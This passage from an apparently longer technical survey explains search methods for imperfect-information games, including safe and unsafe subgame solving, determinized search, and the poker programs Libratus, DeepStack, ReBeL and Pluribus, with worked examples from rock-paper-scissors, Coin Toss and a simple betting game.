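In the slip-of-paper version of the game, the payoffs are opposed again but the opponent can't see the searcher's move. AlphaZero's tree has to put one player first. If the searcher goes first, the search evaluates each move as if the opponent will see it. The program then goes right, with a predicted score of 2 points, although mixing would earn an average of 2.67.

If the opponent moves first in the tree, the program instead plans as if it will see the opponent's choice. It would play left against up and score 6, or right against down and score 3, so it predicts that the opponent will choose down. The program therefore plays right and expects 3, but an opponent that anticipates this plays up and holds it to 2. This tree overvalues the game, while the first undervalues it. More simulations won't fix either tree, because the program's better move depends on how often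 the opponent expects it to play left or right.

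## Hidden information: when an action's value depends on how often it is chosen

In the slip-of-paper game, the searcher did best by going left one time in six, a mixture that AlphaZero's search could not find. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) makes the general point that optimal play often requires randomizing when information is hidden, but never when everything is visible.

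### Rock-paper-scissors with expensive scissors

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The winner normally takes 1 point from the loser, but takes 2 if either player chose scissors. The searcher's points are:

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
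|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher plays rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Searcher plays paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Searcher plays scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Suppose the searcher plays rock with probability *r*, paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s*. An opponent who knows these probabilities earns 2*s* − *p* on average by playing rock, *r* − 2*s* by playing paper and 2*p* − 2*r* by playing scissors. The game is symmetric, so its equilibrium value is 0, and none of the three replies can earn more than 0 against an equilibrium policy. This requires 2*s* ≤ *p*, *r* ≤ 2*s* and *p* ≤ *r*. Together these give *p* ≤ *r* ≤ 2*s* ≤ *p*, so *r* = *p* = 2*s*. The probabilities add up to 1, so the equilibrium policy is rock 0.4, paper 0.4 and scissors 0.2.

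If the searcher has a perfect model of an opponent who plays this equilibrium, rock is worth 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, paper is worth 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0, and scissors is worth 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. Every mixture of these actions is also worth 0, so the values give no reason to prefer the 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 mixture to playing paper every time. Always playing paper does no harm if the opponent never changes, but an opponent who knows the searcher's policy can exploit it.

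| Searcher's policy | Opponent's best reply | Searcher's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper | −1 |
| Always paper | Scissors | −2 |
| Always scissors | Rock | −2 |
| Each one third of the time | Rock | −0.33 |
| Rock 0.4, paper 0.4, scissors 0.2 | Any | 0 |

Even playing rock, paper and scissors equally often loses an average of a third of a point per game to an opponent who always plays rock, because rock wins 2 points against scissors and loses only 1 to paper.

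Ties also make the search very sensitive to small errors in the opponent model. If the network predicts that the opponent will play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19, paper appears to be worth 0.03 and the other two actions −0.02. The searcher then plays paper every time, risking a loss of 2 points a game for an expected gain of 0.03.

The value of rock depends on how often the searcher plays it. At 40%, rock is worth 0. If the searcher raises it to 50% and keeps paper twice as likely as scissors, a prepared opponent switches to paper, and rock then loses a point every time. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this dependence makes AlphaZero's method unsound when information is hidden, because a position defined only by past moves and observations has no single value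 for the search to look up.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos trace the error to the assumption that the opponent's policy is fixed. They instead let the opponent choose among several policies for the rest of the game when the search reaches its depth limit. The opponent must make the same choice in all the positions it can't tell apart. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, the opponent would choose rock, paper or scissors without seeing the searcher's move, which is enough to recover the equilibrium. In poker, a program running on a 4-core processor beat two earlier top programs with fewer than ten policies to choose from at each depth limit. Other poker programs attach values to public belief states, which include the probability of each hand a player might hold.

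### Coin Toss

Unlike a chess program, a poker program can't ignore the parts of the game tree that play can no longer reach. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show why.

A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only the opponent sees it. The opponent can sell the coin or play it. If the opponent plays it, the searcher has to guess how it landed. The opponent's winnings, which the searcher pays, are:

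| | Opponent sells | Opponent plays, searcher guesses heads | Opponent plays, searcher guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | +$0.50 | −$1 | +$1 |
| Coin landed tails | −$0.50 | +$1 | −$1 |

If the searcher guesses heads with probability *h*, the opponent earns an average of 1 − 2*h* dollars by playing a heads coin and 2*h* − 1 dollars by playing a tails coin. When *h* is one quarter, these averages are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same amounts the coins sell for, so the opponent averages zero overall. At any other *h*, the opponent can gain an average of |*h* − 1/4| dollars per game by playing one kind of coin and selling the other. Always guessing heads therefore costs the searcher up to $0.75 per game, and always guessing tails costs up to $0.25.

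How often the searcher should guess heads depends on the selling prices, even though it guesses only when the opponent hasn't sold. If tails coins sold for $0.50 and heads coins for −$0.50, the searcher should guess heads three quarters of the time.

Poker programs usually start from a blueprint, a policy for the whole game that they compute in advance, often by solving a simplified version. When play reaches a particular part of the game (a subgame), the program works out a better policy for that part. The simplest method, unsafe subgame solving, assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far and finds the best policy given the resulting probabilities.

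In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has the opponent play three quarters of its heads coins and half of its tails coins. Heads then make up 60% of the coins the searcher sees played, so the unsafe solver guesses heads every time. If the opponent follows the blueprint, the searcher wins an average of about $0.19 a game. But an opponent who knows the searcher always guesses heads will sell every heads coin, play every tails coin, and win an average of $0.75 a game.

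The opponent decides to play the coin before the searcher guesses, and the guess can't change how the coin landed. If the opponent is known to follow the blueprint, heads is the better guess for a single coin. The prediction fails because the opponent may have decided to play that coin based on how it expected the searcher to guess.

### Letting the opponent opt out

Safe subgame solving keeps the searcher's earlier behavior fixed, since the searcher did follow its blueprint, but no longer assumes how the opponent played. At the start of the subgame, the solver lets the opponent choose, for each private hand or side of the coin, between entering the subgame and taking a fixed payoff. That payoff equals what the opponent could get from that point with its best play against the searcher's blueprint. The solver then computes an equilibrium of this enlarged game, and the searcher plays its own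 strategy from that equilibrium.

In the example's blueprint, the searcher guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. Forfeiting pays the opponent $1. Brown and Sandholm chose this poor policy to keep the example simple. Against it, the opponent earns $0 on average by playing a heads coin and $0.50 by playing a tails coin, so these are the two payments. A searcher that always guesses heads now fails the test, because the opponent would enter with a tails coin and earn $1 instead of $0.50.

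Without forfeits, the opponent gains nothing by entering as long as 1 − 2*h* is at most 0 and 2*h* − 1 is at most 0.50, so *h* can be anything from one half to three quarters. In that range the searcher loses between $0.25 and $0.50 a game to a prepared opponent, no more than the $0.50 it could lose with the blueprint.

The original method, Resolve, accepts any solution that passes the test, including the blueprint itself. Maxmargin looks for the policy that maximizes the smallest reduction in the opponent's earnings across all the opponent's hands. In Coin Toss, that policy is to guess heads five eighths of the time, which lowers the value of playing either coin by $0.25.

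Neither method reaches the best answer, one quarter, because both limit the opponent to at most $0 for playing a heads coin. This limit is stricter than necessary. The opponent could have sold the coin for $0.50, so playing it was a mistake, and the searcher can let the opponent lose less from that mistake without making it profitable. The 2017 paper's "Reach" methods account for this by raising the payment for heads to $0.50 if the selling prices are certain. Maxmargin then guesses heads half the time.

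| How the searcher guesses | Against an opponent who follows the blueprint | Against an opponent who knows the searcher's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | −$0.06 | −$0.50 |
| Unsafe: always heads | +$0.19 | −$0.75 |
| Maxmargin: heads 5/8 of the time | +$0.09 | −$0.38 |
| Maxmargin with Reach: heads 1/2 of the time | +$0.06 | −$0.25 |
| Equilibrium: heads 1/4 of the time | $0 | $0 |

Apart from the blueprint, the policies that earn more against the predicted opponent lose more against a prepared one.

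Brown and Sandholm also tried replacing the payments with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both players played well. In Coin Toss, the correct values are $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails, and only *h* = 1/4 satisfies both. The guarantee is weaker because wrong estimates can make the searcher do worse than the blueprint. But if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the policy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing only how the subgames are played.

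### Exploitability in poker

Full no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many to calculate a policy's exploitability exactly. Brown and Sandholm therefore tested these methods on smaller versions of the game. Their blueprints saved computation by sorting similar hands into buckets and playing every hand in a bucket the same way. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand.

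| Method | Flop game, 200 buckets | Flop game, 2,000 buckets | Flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolve | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach with estimates, allowing for errors in them | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

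Unsafe solving did well in three of the four columns, much better than the methods with a strict guarantee. In the fourth, it started from the best blueprint of the flop game and made that strategy almost ten times as exploitable. The program can't easily tell during play which case it is in. The version with estimates avoided this failure and did about as well as unsafe solving in the other three columns.

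Safe methods had existed for three years by then, but poker programs weren't using them. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* says this was because safe methods did substantially worse than unsafe solving in head-to-head play. The Coin Toss results suggest one reason: when an opponent behaves as predicted, the program that relies most on the prediction does best.

A second experiment tested bets missing from the program's simplified game. Older programs rounded such a bet to the nearest size in the simplified game. In a small game with one bet size left out, the leading rounding method had an exploitability of 1,465. Nested subgame solving, which solves a new subgame after each missing bet, reduced this to 119 with the best safe method and 148 with the unsafe one.

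### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm used these methods in Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus computed its blueprint by playing simulated hands against itself. For each action at each decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the mixture it was using. It chose actions with higher regret more often. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, if one copy played too much paper, the other would build up regret for not playing scissors. As the second copy played more scissors, paper would earn the first copy less. The two policies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages over all the games approach an equilibrium.

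In a match, Libratus mostly followed the blueprint for the first two rounds of betting. From the third round on, it solved a new subgame in response to every bet, using estimated payments. Solving these subgames made a large difference against Baby Tartanian8, the leading earlier program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the full program won by 63 ± 28.

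In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the two-player game. It won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands and beat each of them individually. Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers worked, put Libratus's winnings at about $1.8 million in chips.

The professionals looked for weaknesses in Libratus throughout the match. Each night, Libratus took some of the opening-round bet sizes they had used most, favoring those furthest from any size in its blueprint, and computed game-theoretic responses to them. It mostly didn't try to predict how these players would play. Brown and Sandholm explain that a program that adjusts to exploit an opponent's mistakes usually becomes exploitable itself.

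### Guessing the cards and searching as if they were visible

Subgame solving must track every hand the players might hold. Many programs use a much simpler method called determinized search, or perfect information Monte Carlo. As *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026) describes it, the program fills in the hidden information consistently with the game so far and fixes any future dice rolls or card draws. It can then search the result with a method made for games like chess. It repeats this for many random deals and combines the results, for example by choosing the move with the highest average.

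This method can't discover bluffing, however many deals it samples. Suppose the searcher and the opponent each put $1 in a pot. The searcher is equally likely to hold a high or a low card, and the opponent always holds a middle one. The searcher can either check, in which case the higher card takes the pot, or bet another $1, in which case the opponent folds or calls.

If the searcher bets only its high cards, an opponent who knows this folds to every bet. The searcher wins $1 with a high card and loses $1 with a low one, for an average of $0. If it bets every card, the opponent always calls, which raises the stakes to $2, and the average is still $0. If it bets every high card and a third of its low cards, it earns an average of $0.33 whether the opponent calls or folds.

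Determinized search fills in the deal, then treats both cards as visible. In this imaginary game, an opponent who sees that the searcher holds a low card calls and wins $2, so the searcher never bluffs. An opponent who sees a high card folds, so betting a high card appears no better than checking. The search never models an opponent who is unsure which card the searcher holds. The course notes *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games* point out that such a search also never chooses an action to gather information or hide it from an opponent.

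Another example in the notes doesn't need an opponent. Road A leads to a pot of gold. Road B leads to a fork, with two pots of gold down one branch and a speeding bus down the other, and you don't know which is which. Each sampled world fixes which branch has the gold, so the search values road B at two pots and chooses it. But when you reach the fork, you have to guess. This error is called strategy fusion, because the search combines plans that require different actions in situations you can't tell apart.

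A second error, non-locality, comes from ignoring how the opponent's private information affects which situations arise. In Coin Toss, which coins the searcher sees played depends on what the opponent could have got by selling them. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) reduces strategy fusion by evaluating all the sampled positions in a single shared tree. In Phantom Go, where players can't see each other's stones, this raised the win rate against the same opponents from 59% to 88%. The paper doesn't present the shared tree as a solution to non-locality.

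### Why determinized search is still in use

These errors don't always weaken play much. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) compared the method with equilibrium play in thousands of small artificial games. The method did worst when a player's last move often decided the result. It also needs play to gradually reveal hidden information. Every card played in bridge or skat, a three-player German card game, reveals something, while a bet in poker doesn't directly reveal any cards.

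They also estimated how many points the method loses in skat. About 15% of games were still undecided with three tricks to go, and in those games it lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a near-equilibrium solution. This comes to about 11 points over a 180-deal tournament, where luck and other variation produce a standard deviation of 778 points.

Convenience is another reason to use determinized search. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had language models write the rules of games as code, then searched that code to choose moves. He used determinized search for games with hidden information because it let him reuse the planner he already had for those without it.

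*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) used a form of it for competitive play in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which a battle starts with about 2^101 possible hidden states. The program drafts plans for its whole turn and samples up to 384 possible combinations of the opponent's hand and deck. It plays out one turn of replies in each and chooses the plan with the best average value according to its network. Under the competition's time limit of 200 milliseconds per move, it won 51.35% of 10,000 battles against ByteRL, the competition champion, which doesn't search. The same network won 26.8% without the search.

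Results depend heavily on the game and the program. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), trained networks that didn't search beat a determinized search in 66% to 69% of games.

Rubin measured the properties that Long and colleagues had identified and found them favorable: hidden cards are revealed quickly, and different guesses about them usually lead to the same winner. He also trained an opponent to beat each program. The searching program was harder to exploit than ByteRL, but its trained opponent still won 62% of games when the program sampled 16 possible worlds and 69% when it sampled 64, compared with about 90% against ByteRL. Rubin didn't run this test on the version that searches more and beat ByteRL under the time limit.

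## Poker programs that plan for every hand they might hold

In the two-card betting game, the searcher earned the most by always betting with a high card and betting a third of the time with a low one. Determinized search couldn't find this policy because it assumes the opponent can see the searcher's card. A real opponent sees only the bet, and what it can infer from the bet depends on how often the searcher bets with each card.

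| Share of low cards the searcher bets | Chance that a bet means a high card | Opponent's best reply | Result of betting a high card | Result of betting a low card | Searcher's average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Fold | $1 | – | $0 |
| One sixth | 86% | Fold | $1 | $1 | $0.17 |
| One third | 75% | Either | $1 or $2 | $1 or −$2 | $0.33 |
| Two thirds | 60% | Call | $2 | −$2 | $0.17 |
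| All | 50% | Call | $2 | −$2 | $0 |

A searcher with the high card bets it in every row. Whether that bet earns $1 or $2 depends on what the searcher would have done with the low card. Three poker programs, DeepStack, Pluribus and ReBeL, therefore work out a policy for every hand they might hold before acting on the one they do hold. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that if a player bets in a given situation only with the best possible hand, the opponents will know to fold. The method resembles updateless choice, which also compares whole mappings from observations to actions, but the designers justify it by what opponents can infer from a bet.

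A search that ignores the other hands a player might hold can fail completely. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023), in *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, describe a small game of Battleships in which the shots so far leave two possible positions for a ship on each side. The searcher knows where its own ship is. If it searches only the situations it considers possible, its imagined opponent also knows where that ship is and wins within two turns. The searcher needs at least three turns to win, so every shot appears to lose and the search is no better than shooting at random. If the search also includes the other possible position of the searcher's ship, the imagined opponent has to guess, and the searcher has a real chance of winning.

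Some programs leave part of this error in place to save computation. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts ReBeL's method to competitive Pokémon battles. It tracks probabilities for the opponent's hidden choices but treats the searching player's own choices, such as which Pokémon are in reserve, as known to both players.

### The referee

Brown and colleagues explain ReBeL's approach by comparing two versions of a card game. In the first, each of two players gets one private card from a deck of 52, and on each turn a player folds, calls or raises. In the second, only a referee can see the cards, so the players don't know even their own. On their turn, players announce how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards. The referee then draws an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the card the player actually has, and carries it out.

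Everyone hears the announcement, so everyone learns the same thing from the action. Suppose a player announces that it will always raise with an ace and will raise one time in four with any other card. If the referee then raises, both players calculate that the chance that the announcing player has an ace has gone up from 4 in 52, or about 8%, to 4/(4 + 48 × 1/4), or 25%.

A public belief state consists of what everyone has seen and the probabilities of each player's private information. In the 52-card game, it contains 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. An action in this game is an announcement of 156 probabilities, three for each of the 52 cards. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible pairs of cards, so a public belief state contains 2,652 probabilities.

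The second game has no private information, like chess, because both players always know the full public belief state. Unlike in chess, its positions and moves are long lists of numbers. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, so a search can stop early and use that value, as AlphaZero does. But the search can't try every possible announcement, so ReBeL starts with rough policies and improves them step by step.

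### What common knowledge assumes

Players in real poker make no such announcements, so the referee's game matches the ordinary one only if each player already knows what the other would have announced. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the rules and all the players' policies, including any search a program does during play, are common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In effect, they assume that an opponent has a copy of the search program and can run it on every hand the program might hold. Only the outcomes of random draws stay secret. One of their arguments for the assumption is that an opponent who plays repeatedly would eventually work out the policy anyway.

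It is cautious to assume that the opponent knows the searcher's policy, because an opponent who knows less can't do more damage. The searcher may win less against a weak player than it could have, but in a two-player zero-sum game the assumption doesn't make it exploitable.

Assuming that the searcher knows the opponent's policy is riskier. When a real opponent raises, the searcher sees the raise but not how often the opponent would have raised with other cards. If the opponent raises with every hand, the chance that they hold an ace is still 8% after the raise, and a searcher that calculates 25% will fold too often.

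### How ReBeL learns

ReBeL trains by playing against itself. Each cycle starts from a public belief state, and ReBeL builds the game tree from there to the end of the current betting round. It gives both players a rough initial policy for every hand. Those policies determine how likely each hand is where the tree ends. ReBeL feeds these beliefs into its value network, which estimates what each possible hand is worth there. ReBeL then uses these estimates to calculate regrets, as Libratus did, and adjusts both policies. The new policies imply new beliefs, so ReBeL queries the network again. It repeats this for a set number of iterations, *T*.

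In the two-card game, suppose the searcher's current policy bets with half its low cards. A bet then means a high card 67% of the time. An accurate network would return $2 for the high card and −$2 for the low one, because the opponent should call. The searcher therefore bluffs less. Once it bluffs with fewer than a third of its low cards, the opponent should fold, so bluffing becomes profitable and the searcher bluffs more. Over many iterations, its average bluffing rate approaches one third. ReBeL's prediction of what happens beyond the tree is responsive, since it changes with the policy the searcher is considering.

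After the last iteration, ReBeL averages each hand's values at the start of the tree across the iterations and adds the averages to the network's training data. It can also train a second network to suggest starting policies for later searches. It then picks one iteration at random, follows that iteration's policies to a point where the tree stopped, and begins the next cycle from the beliefs there. Along the way, one of the two players makes a random move a quarter of the time, so that the network also learns about unusual situations. The cycles repeat until the hand ends.

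The network's weights start out random, so its initial estimates are useless. But a search that reaches the end of the game uses the real payoffs, so the network learns accurate values for late positions first. Searches from earlier positions then use those values.

Brown and colleagues prove that this procedure works in any two-player zero-sum game, given an idealized network that perfectly stores the latest value computed for each belief state. The error in the network's values is then at most *C*/√*T* for any belief state that could come up in play, where *C* depends on the game. Quadrupling the number of iterations, *T*, halves this limit. A second theorem shows that, with an imperfect network, ReBeL's policy is still close to an equilibrium if the network's errors are small. Neither theorem gives the size of a real poker network's errors.

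The poker version also departs from the proof because, for efficiency, it uses a modified search algorithm that Brown and colleagues haven't proved sound. With this algorithm, ReBeL beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program trained the same way with a proven algorithm lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3 thousandths.

The guarantee doesn't extend to games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum. Even in two-player games, the network needs an input for every private hand a player might hold, which is manageable with 1,326 hands but impossible in games with much more hidden information.

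### Playing someone who announces nothing

In a real match, ReBeL has no access to its opponent's policy, so it can't determine which public belief state it is in. Computing an equilibrium policy for the opponent and assuming the opponent has followed it would be unsafe subgame solving. In the rock-paper-scissors variant with higher stakes for scissors, a tiny error in the computed policy is again enough to make the searcher play paper every time.

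ReBeL instead plays matches as it did in training, but without the random exploratory moves. It picks one of the search's iterations at random, assumes that both players have been following the policies from that iteration, and carries the resulting beliefs into its next search. A single iteration's policy may be very unbalanced, such as always playing rock, but this does no harm if ReBeL selects such a policy 40% of the time and the opponent can't tell which iteration it picked. Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting play is close to an equilibrium on average, without the alternative payoffs that safe subgame solving uses to limit exploitability. ReBeL gives later iterations more weight so that it is less likely to pick an early, poor one.

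During a match, ReBeL therefore interprets bets using the policies it computed for itself, so its beliefs are not its best guess about the actual opponent. If that opponent bluffs constantly, ReBeL doesn't learn to call more often, although the theorem protects it from losing as a result.

### Where the announcements change the game

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ordinary game and the referee's game can have different equilibria, although Brown and colleagues call the two games strategically identical. In the referee's version of the rock-paper-scissors variant, the first player announces the equilibrium mixture. The second player can then play anything, even paper every time, without doing worse on average. This is an equilibrium of the referee's game because the first player has to commit before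 the second one chooses. But in the ordinary game, an opponent can exploit a player who always plays paper. Sokota and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the referee's game can correspond to a maximally exploitable policy in the ordinary game.

Teammates don't have this problem, because a player gains nothing by exploiting a partner. For some games with shared payoffs, the change introduces one imaginary coordinator who chooses the whole team's policies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calls this an "exact reduction", meaning that a theorem guarantees that it preserves the game's values and solutions.

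ReBeL's random iteration and the payments in safe subgame solving both get around the problem in competitive games, but Sokota and colleagues point out that each has drawbacks. ReBeL has to keep playing the policy from its search until the end of the part of the game it searched, so it can't search again after each action. It also has to run as many iterations in a match as it did in training. Safe subgame solving has to estimate the payments separately from self-play, and a tiny change in the estimates can abruptly change the policy.

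They proposed giving each player a small bonus for playing unpredictably, so that the open and ordinary games have the same unique equilibrium. They tested the idea on the rock-paper-scissors variant. Without the bonus, the solver approached an equilibrium of the open game, but the second player's policy stayed highly exploitable in the ordinary game. With a bonus that gradually shrank to nothing, exploitability in the ordinary game approached zero as well. They hadn't yet compared the method with ReBeL in a large game.

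### DeepStack keeps a value for each hand

DeepStack came out three years before ReBeL and was the first poker program to combine a sound search of this kind with a learned value function. It stores two lists between decisions (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). One gives the probability that DeepStack would have reached this point with each hand, based on its own policy. In the two-card game, someone watching DeepStack bet would assign 75% to the high card, and DeepStack's list would contain the same 75% even when it holds the low card.

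The other list gives, for each hand the opponent might have, the amount the opponent could expect to win if it had reached this point with that hand. These values work like the payments in Coin Toss. When DeepStack has to act, it computes a new policy for the rest of the game that doesn't let the opponent do better than the listed value with any hand. It uses this policy for one action and then discards it.

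DeepStack starts each search with two lists, one giving the probability of each hand it might hold and the other limiting what the opponent can earn with each hand. It updates both lists after its own action and leaves them unchanged after the opponent's. It doesn't need to infer the opponent's cards from a bet, because its next policy has to work whichever hands the opponent chose to bet. ReBeL, by contrast, needs beliefs about both players' hands to start a search.

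DeepStack's search also ends at a value network that takes both players' hand probabilities as input and returns a value for each hand. Moravčík and colleagues prove that DeepStack's exploitability is less than *k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*, where ε is the largest error in the network's values, *T* is the number of iterations, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the game. To decide in under five seconds, however, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction invalidates the guarantee.

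The two programs trained their networks differently. To train DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues generated 11 million random poker situations in advance and solved them. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random. DeepStack used poker knowledge to generate more realistic situations and to group similar hands. When Brown and colleagues trained a network on random beliefs without such help, in a shortened version of hold'em, it learned nothing useful, while a network trained by self-play did well.

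### Pluribus lets every player choose how to continue

Pluribus plays six-player hold'em. DeepStack's method has to solve huge numbers of situations in advance, each with different beliefs, and every added player increases the computation required. Brown and Sandholm judged that the method might not be feasible with six players, so Pluribus has no network that assigns a value to each set of beliefs. Where its search stops, each player still in the hand, including Pluribus, chooses one of four policies, or a mixture of them, for the rest of the game.

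The first of these policies is the blueprint, which Pluribus computed in advance by self-play. The others lean toward folding, calling or raising. To get the folding version, for example, Pluribus multiplies the blueprint's probability of folding by five and rescales the rest. Where the blueprint folds 20% of the time, this version folds 56% of the time. In the two-player program that introduced the technique, only the opponent could choose among policies, and Brown and Sandholm found that this made the searcher too defensive.

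The two-card game shows why giving the opponent a choice of policies can replace a network. If the opponent can choose between always folding and always calling, it calls when the searcher bluffs too much and folds when the searcher bluffs too little. These two options reproduce every row of the table. If the opponent has only its equilibrium policy, which is to fold one time in three, betting a low card loses an average of $1, the same as checking it. Every amount of bluffing then has the same value in the search, although the opponent could exploit every amount except one third. Kubíček and colleagues therefore treat a set of continuation policies as another form of value function. How well it works depends on whether the set includes a good response to each mistake the searcher might make.

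Pluribus uses a less careful method called unsafe subgame solving. It tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 possible hands for every player, including itself, and updates these probabilities after each betting round as if everyone had followed the policies it computed. Brown and Sandholm chose this method because it tends to win more in practice and made the search about four times as fast. To reduce the risk from assuming that everyone followed those policies, Pluribus always searches from the start of the current betting round. The search then allows for opponents having departed from the computed policy during that round, but still assumes they followed it in earlier rounds.

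Even a perfect search wouldn't give Pluribus the guarantee that two-player programs aim for. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes a different equilibrium and takes its own place in it, the players probably won't end up evenly spaced. Schmid notes that it isn't clear what policy a program should aim for in multiplayer games. Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong human players consistently.

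### Results against people and prepared opponents

The table gives winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand in the two-player game loses 750. All the results except Libratus's use a statistical method that removes much of the luck.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program won by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 |
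| Libratus, 2017 | Four specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 | 10,000 | 48 ± 25 |
| ReBeL, 2020 | Dong Kim, one of Libratus's four opponents | 7,500 | 165 ± 69 |

The margins can't be used to rank the programs, because the opponents and games differed. In a second test of Pluribus, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it, and the copies won by an average of 32 ± 15. The copies didn't know who was at the table and never changed their policy in response to an opponent, so they couldn't deliberately team up. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ReBeL as unifying Libratus's search with DeepStack's learning, but ReBeL's margin against Baby Tartanian8 was 9, well below Libratus's 63.

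These matches don't measure exploitability, since none of the human players had a copy of the program they were playing. Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against a program that had access to its action probabilities. The test program works out which hands DeepStack could have at each point and picks the best reply, assuming there will be no more betting. It won between 3,302 and 4,675 thousandths of a big blind per hand from three older poker programs. Against DeepStack it lost more than 350, although a stronger attack might have won.

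In small versions of the bluffing game Liar's Dice, Brown and colleagues put an upper limit of around 0.02 on ReBeL's exploitability, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for a standard algorithm that solved the whole game with the same number of iterations.

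## Search when too much is hidden: Stratego and Fog of War chess

DeepStack and ReBeL can keep a number for each of the 1,326 hands a player might hold in Texas hold'em. In Stratego, a war game on a ten-by-ten board, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the first move. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, far too many for a program to keep a number for each.

Kubíček and colleagues calculate that even in a game as small as Battleships on a five-by-five board, a safe search that looks one move ahead near the start of the game has to cover more than 10^10 lines of play. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, explain that a search over public belief states divides its computing time among all the situations consistent with what everyone has seen, although the player is in only one of them. If the players share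 no information, such a search has to solve the entire game.

Two recent programs search without covering every possibility. Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, recalculates only its current decision and limits how far the result can differ from its trained policy. Obscuro, which plays a form of chess with hidden pieces, computes policies for both players but leaves out most of the positions that a poker program would include.

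### How Ataraxos chooses a move

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained Ataraxos by self-play for less than $8,000. One of its networks arranges the pieces at the start. A second, the move network, gives a probability for each legal move and estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. A third, the belief network, was trained on self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see.

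Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network. It tries every legal move in each sampled arrangement, lets the move network play both sides for the next 39 moves, and records the network's estimate of the final position. It runs about 1,000 of these playouts in total. The average result for a move *a* is its estimated value *q*(*a*), on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

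Ataraxos doesn't simply play the move with the highest value. It gives each move a probability proportional to

[*e*^*q*(*a*) × ρ(*a*)^α × π(*a*)^β]^(1/(α + β))

where π(*a*) is the move network's probability and ρ(*a*) is the probability under a "magnet" policy that picks a movable piece at random and then moves it at random. This formula gives the policy with the highest average value after two penalties, one for departing from the magnet, with strength α = 0.002, and one for departing from the move network, with strength β = 0.02. Ataraxos then draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

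For example, suppose there are two legal moves, and the magnet gives them equal probability. The move network plays the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, but the second scores 0.02 higher in the playouts, which is equivalent to turning one loss into a win every hundred games. The formula raises the second move's probability from 40% to 63%. Without the penalty for deviating from the move network's probabilities, it would raise it to more than 99.99%.

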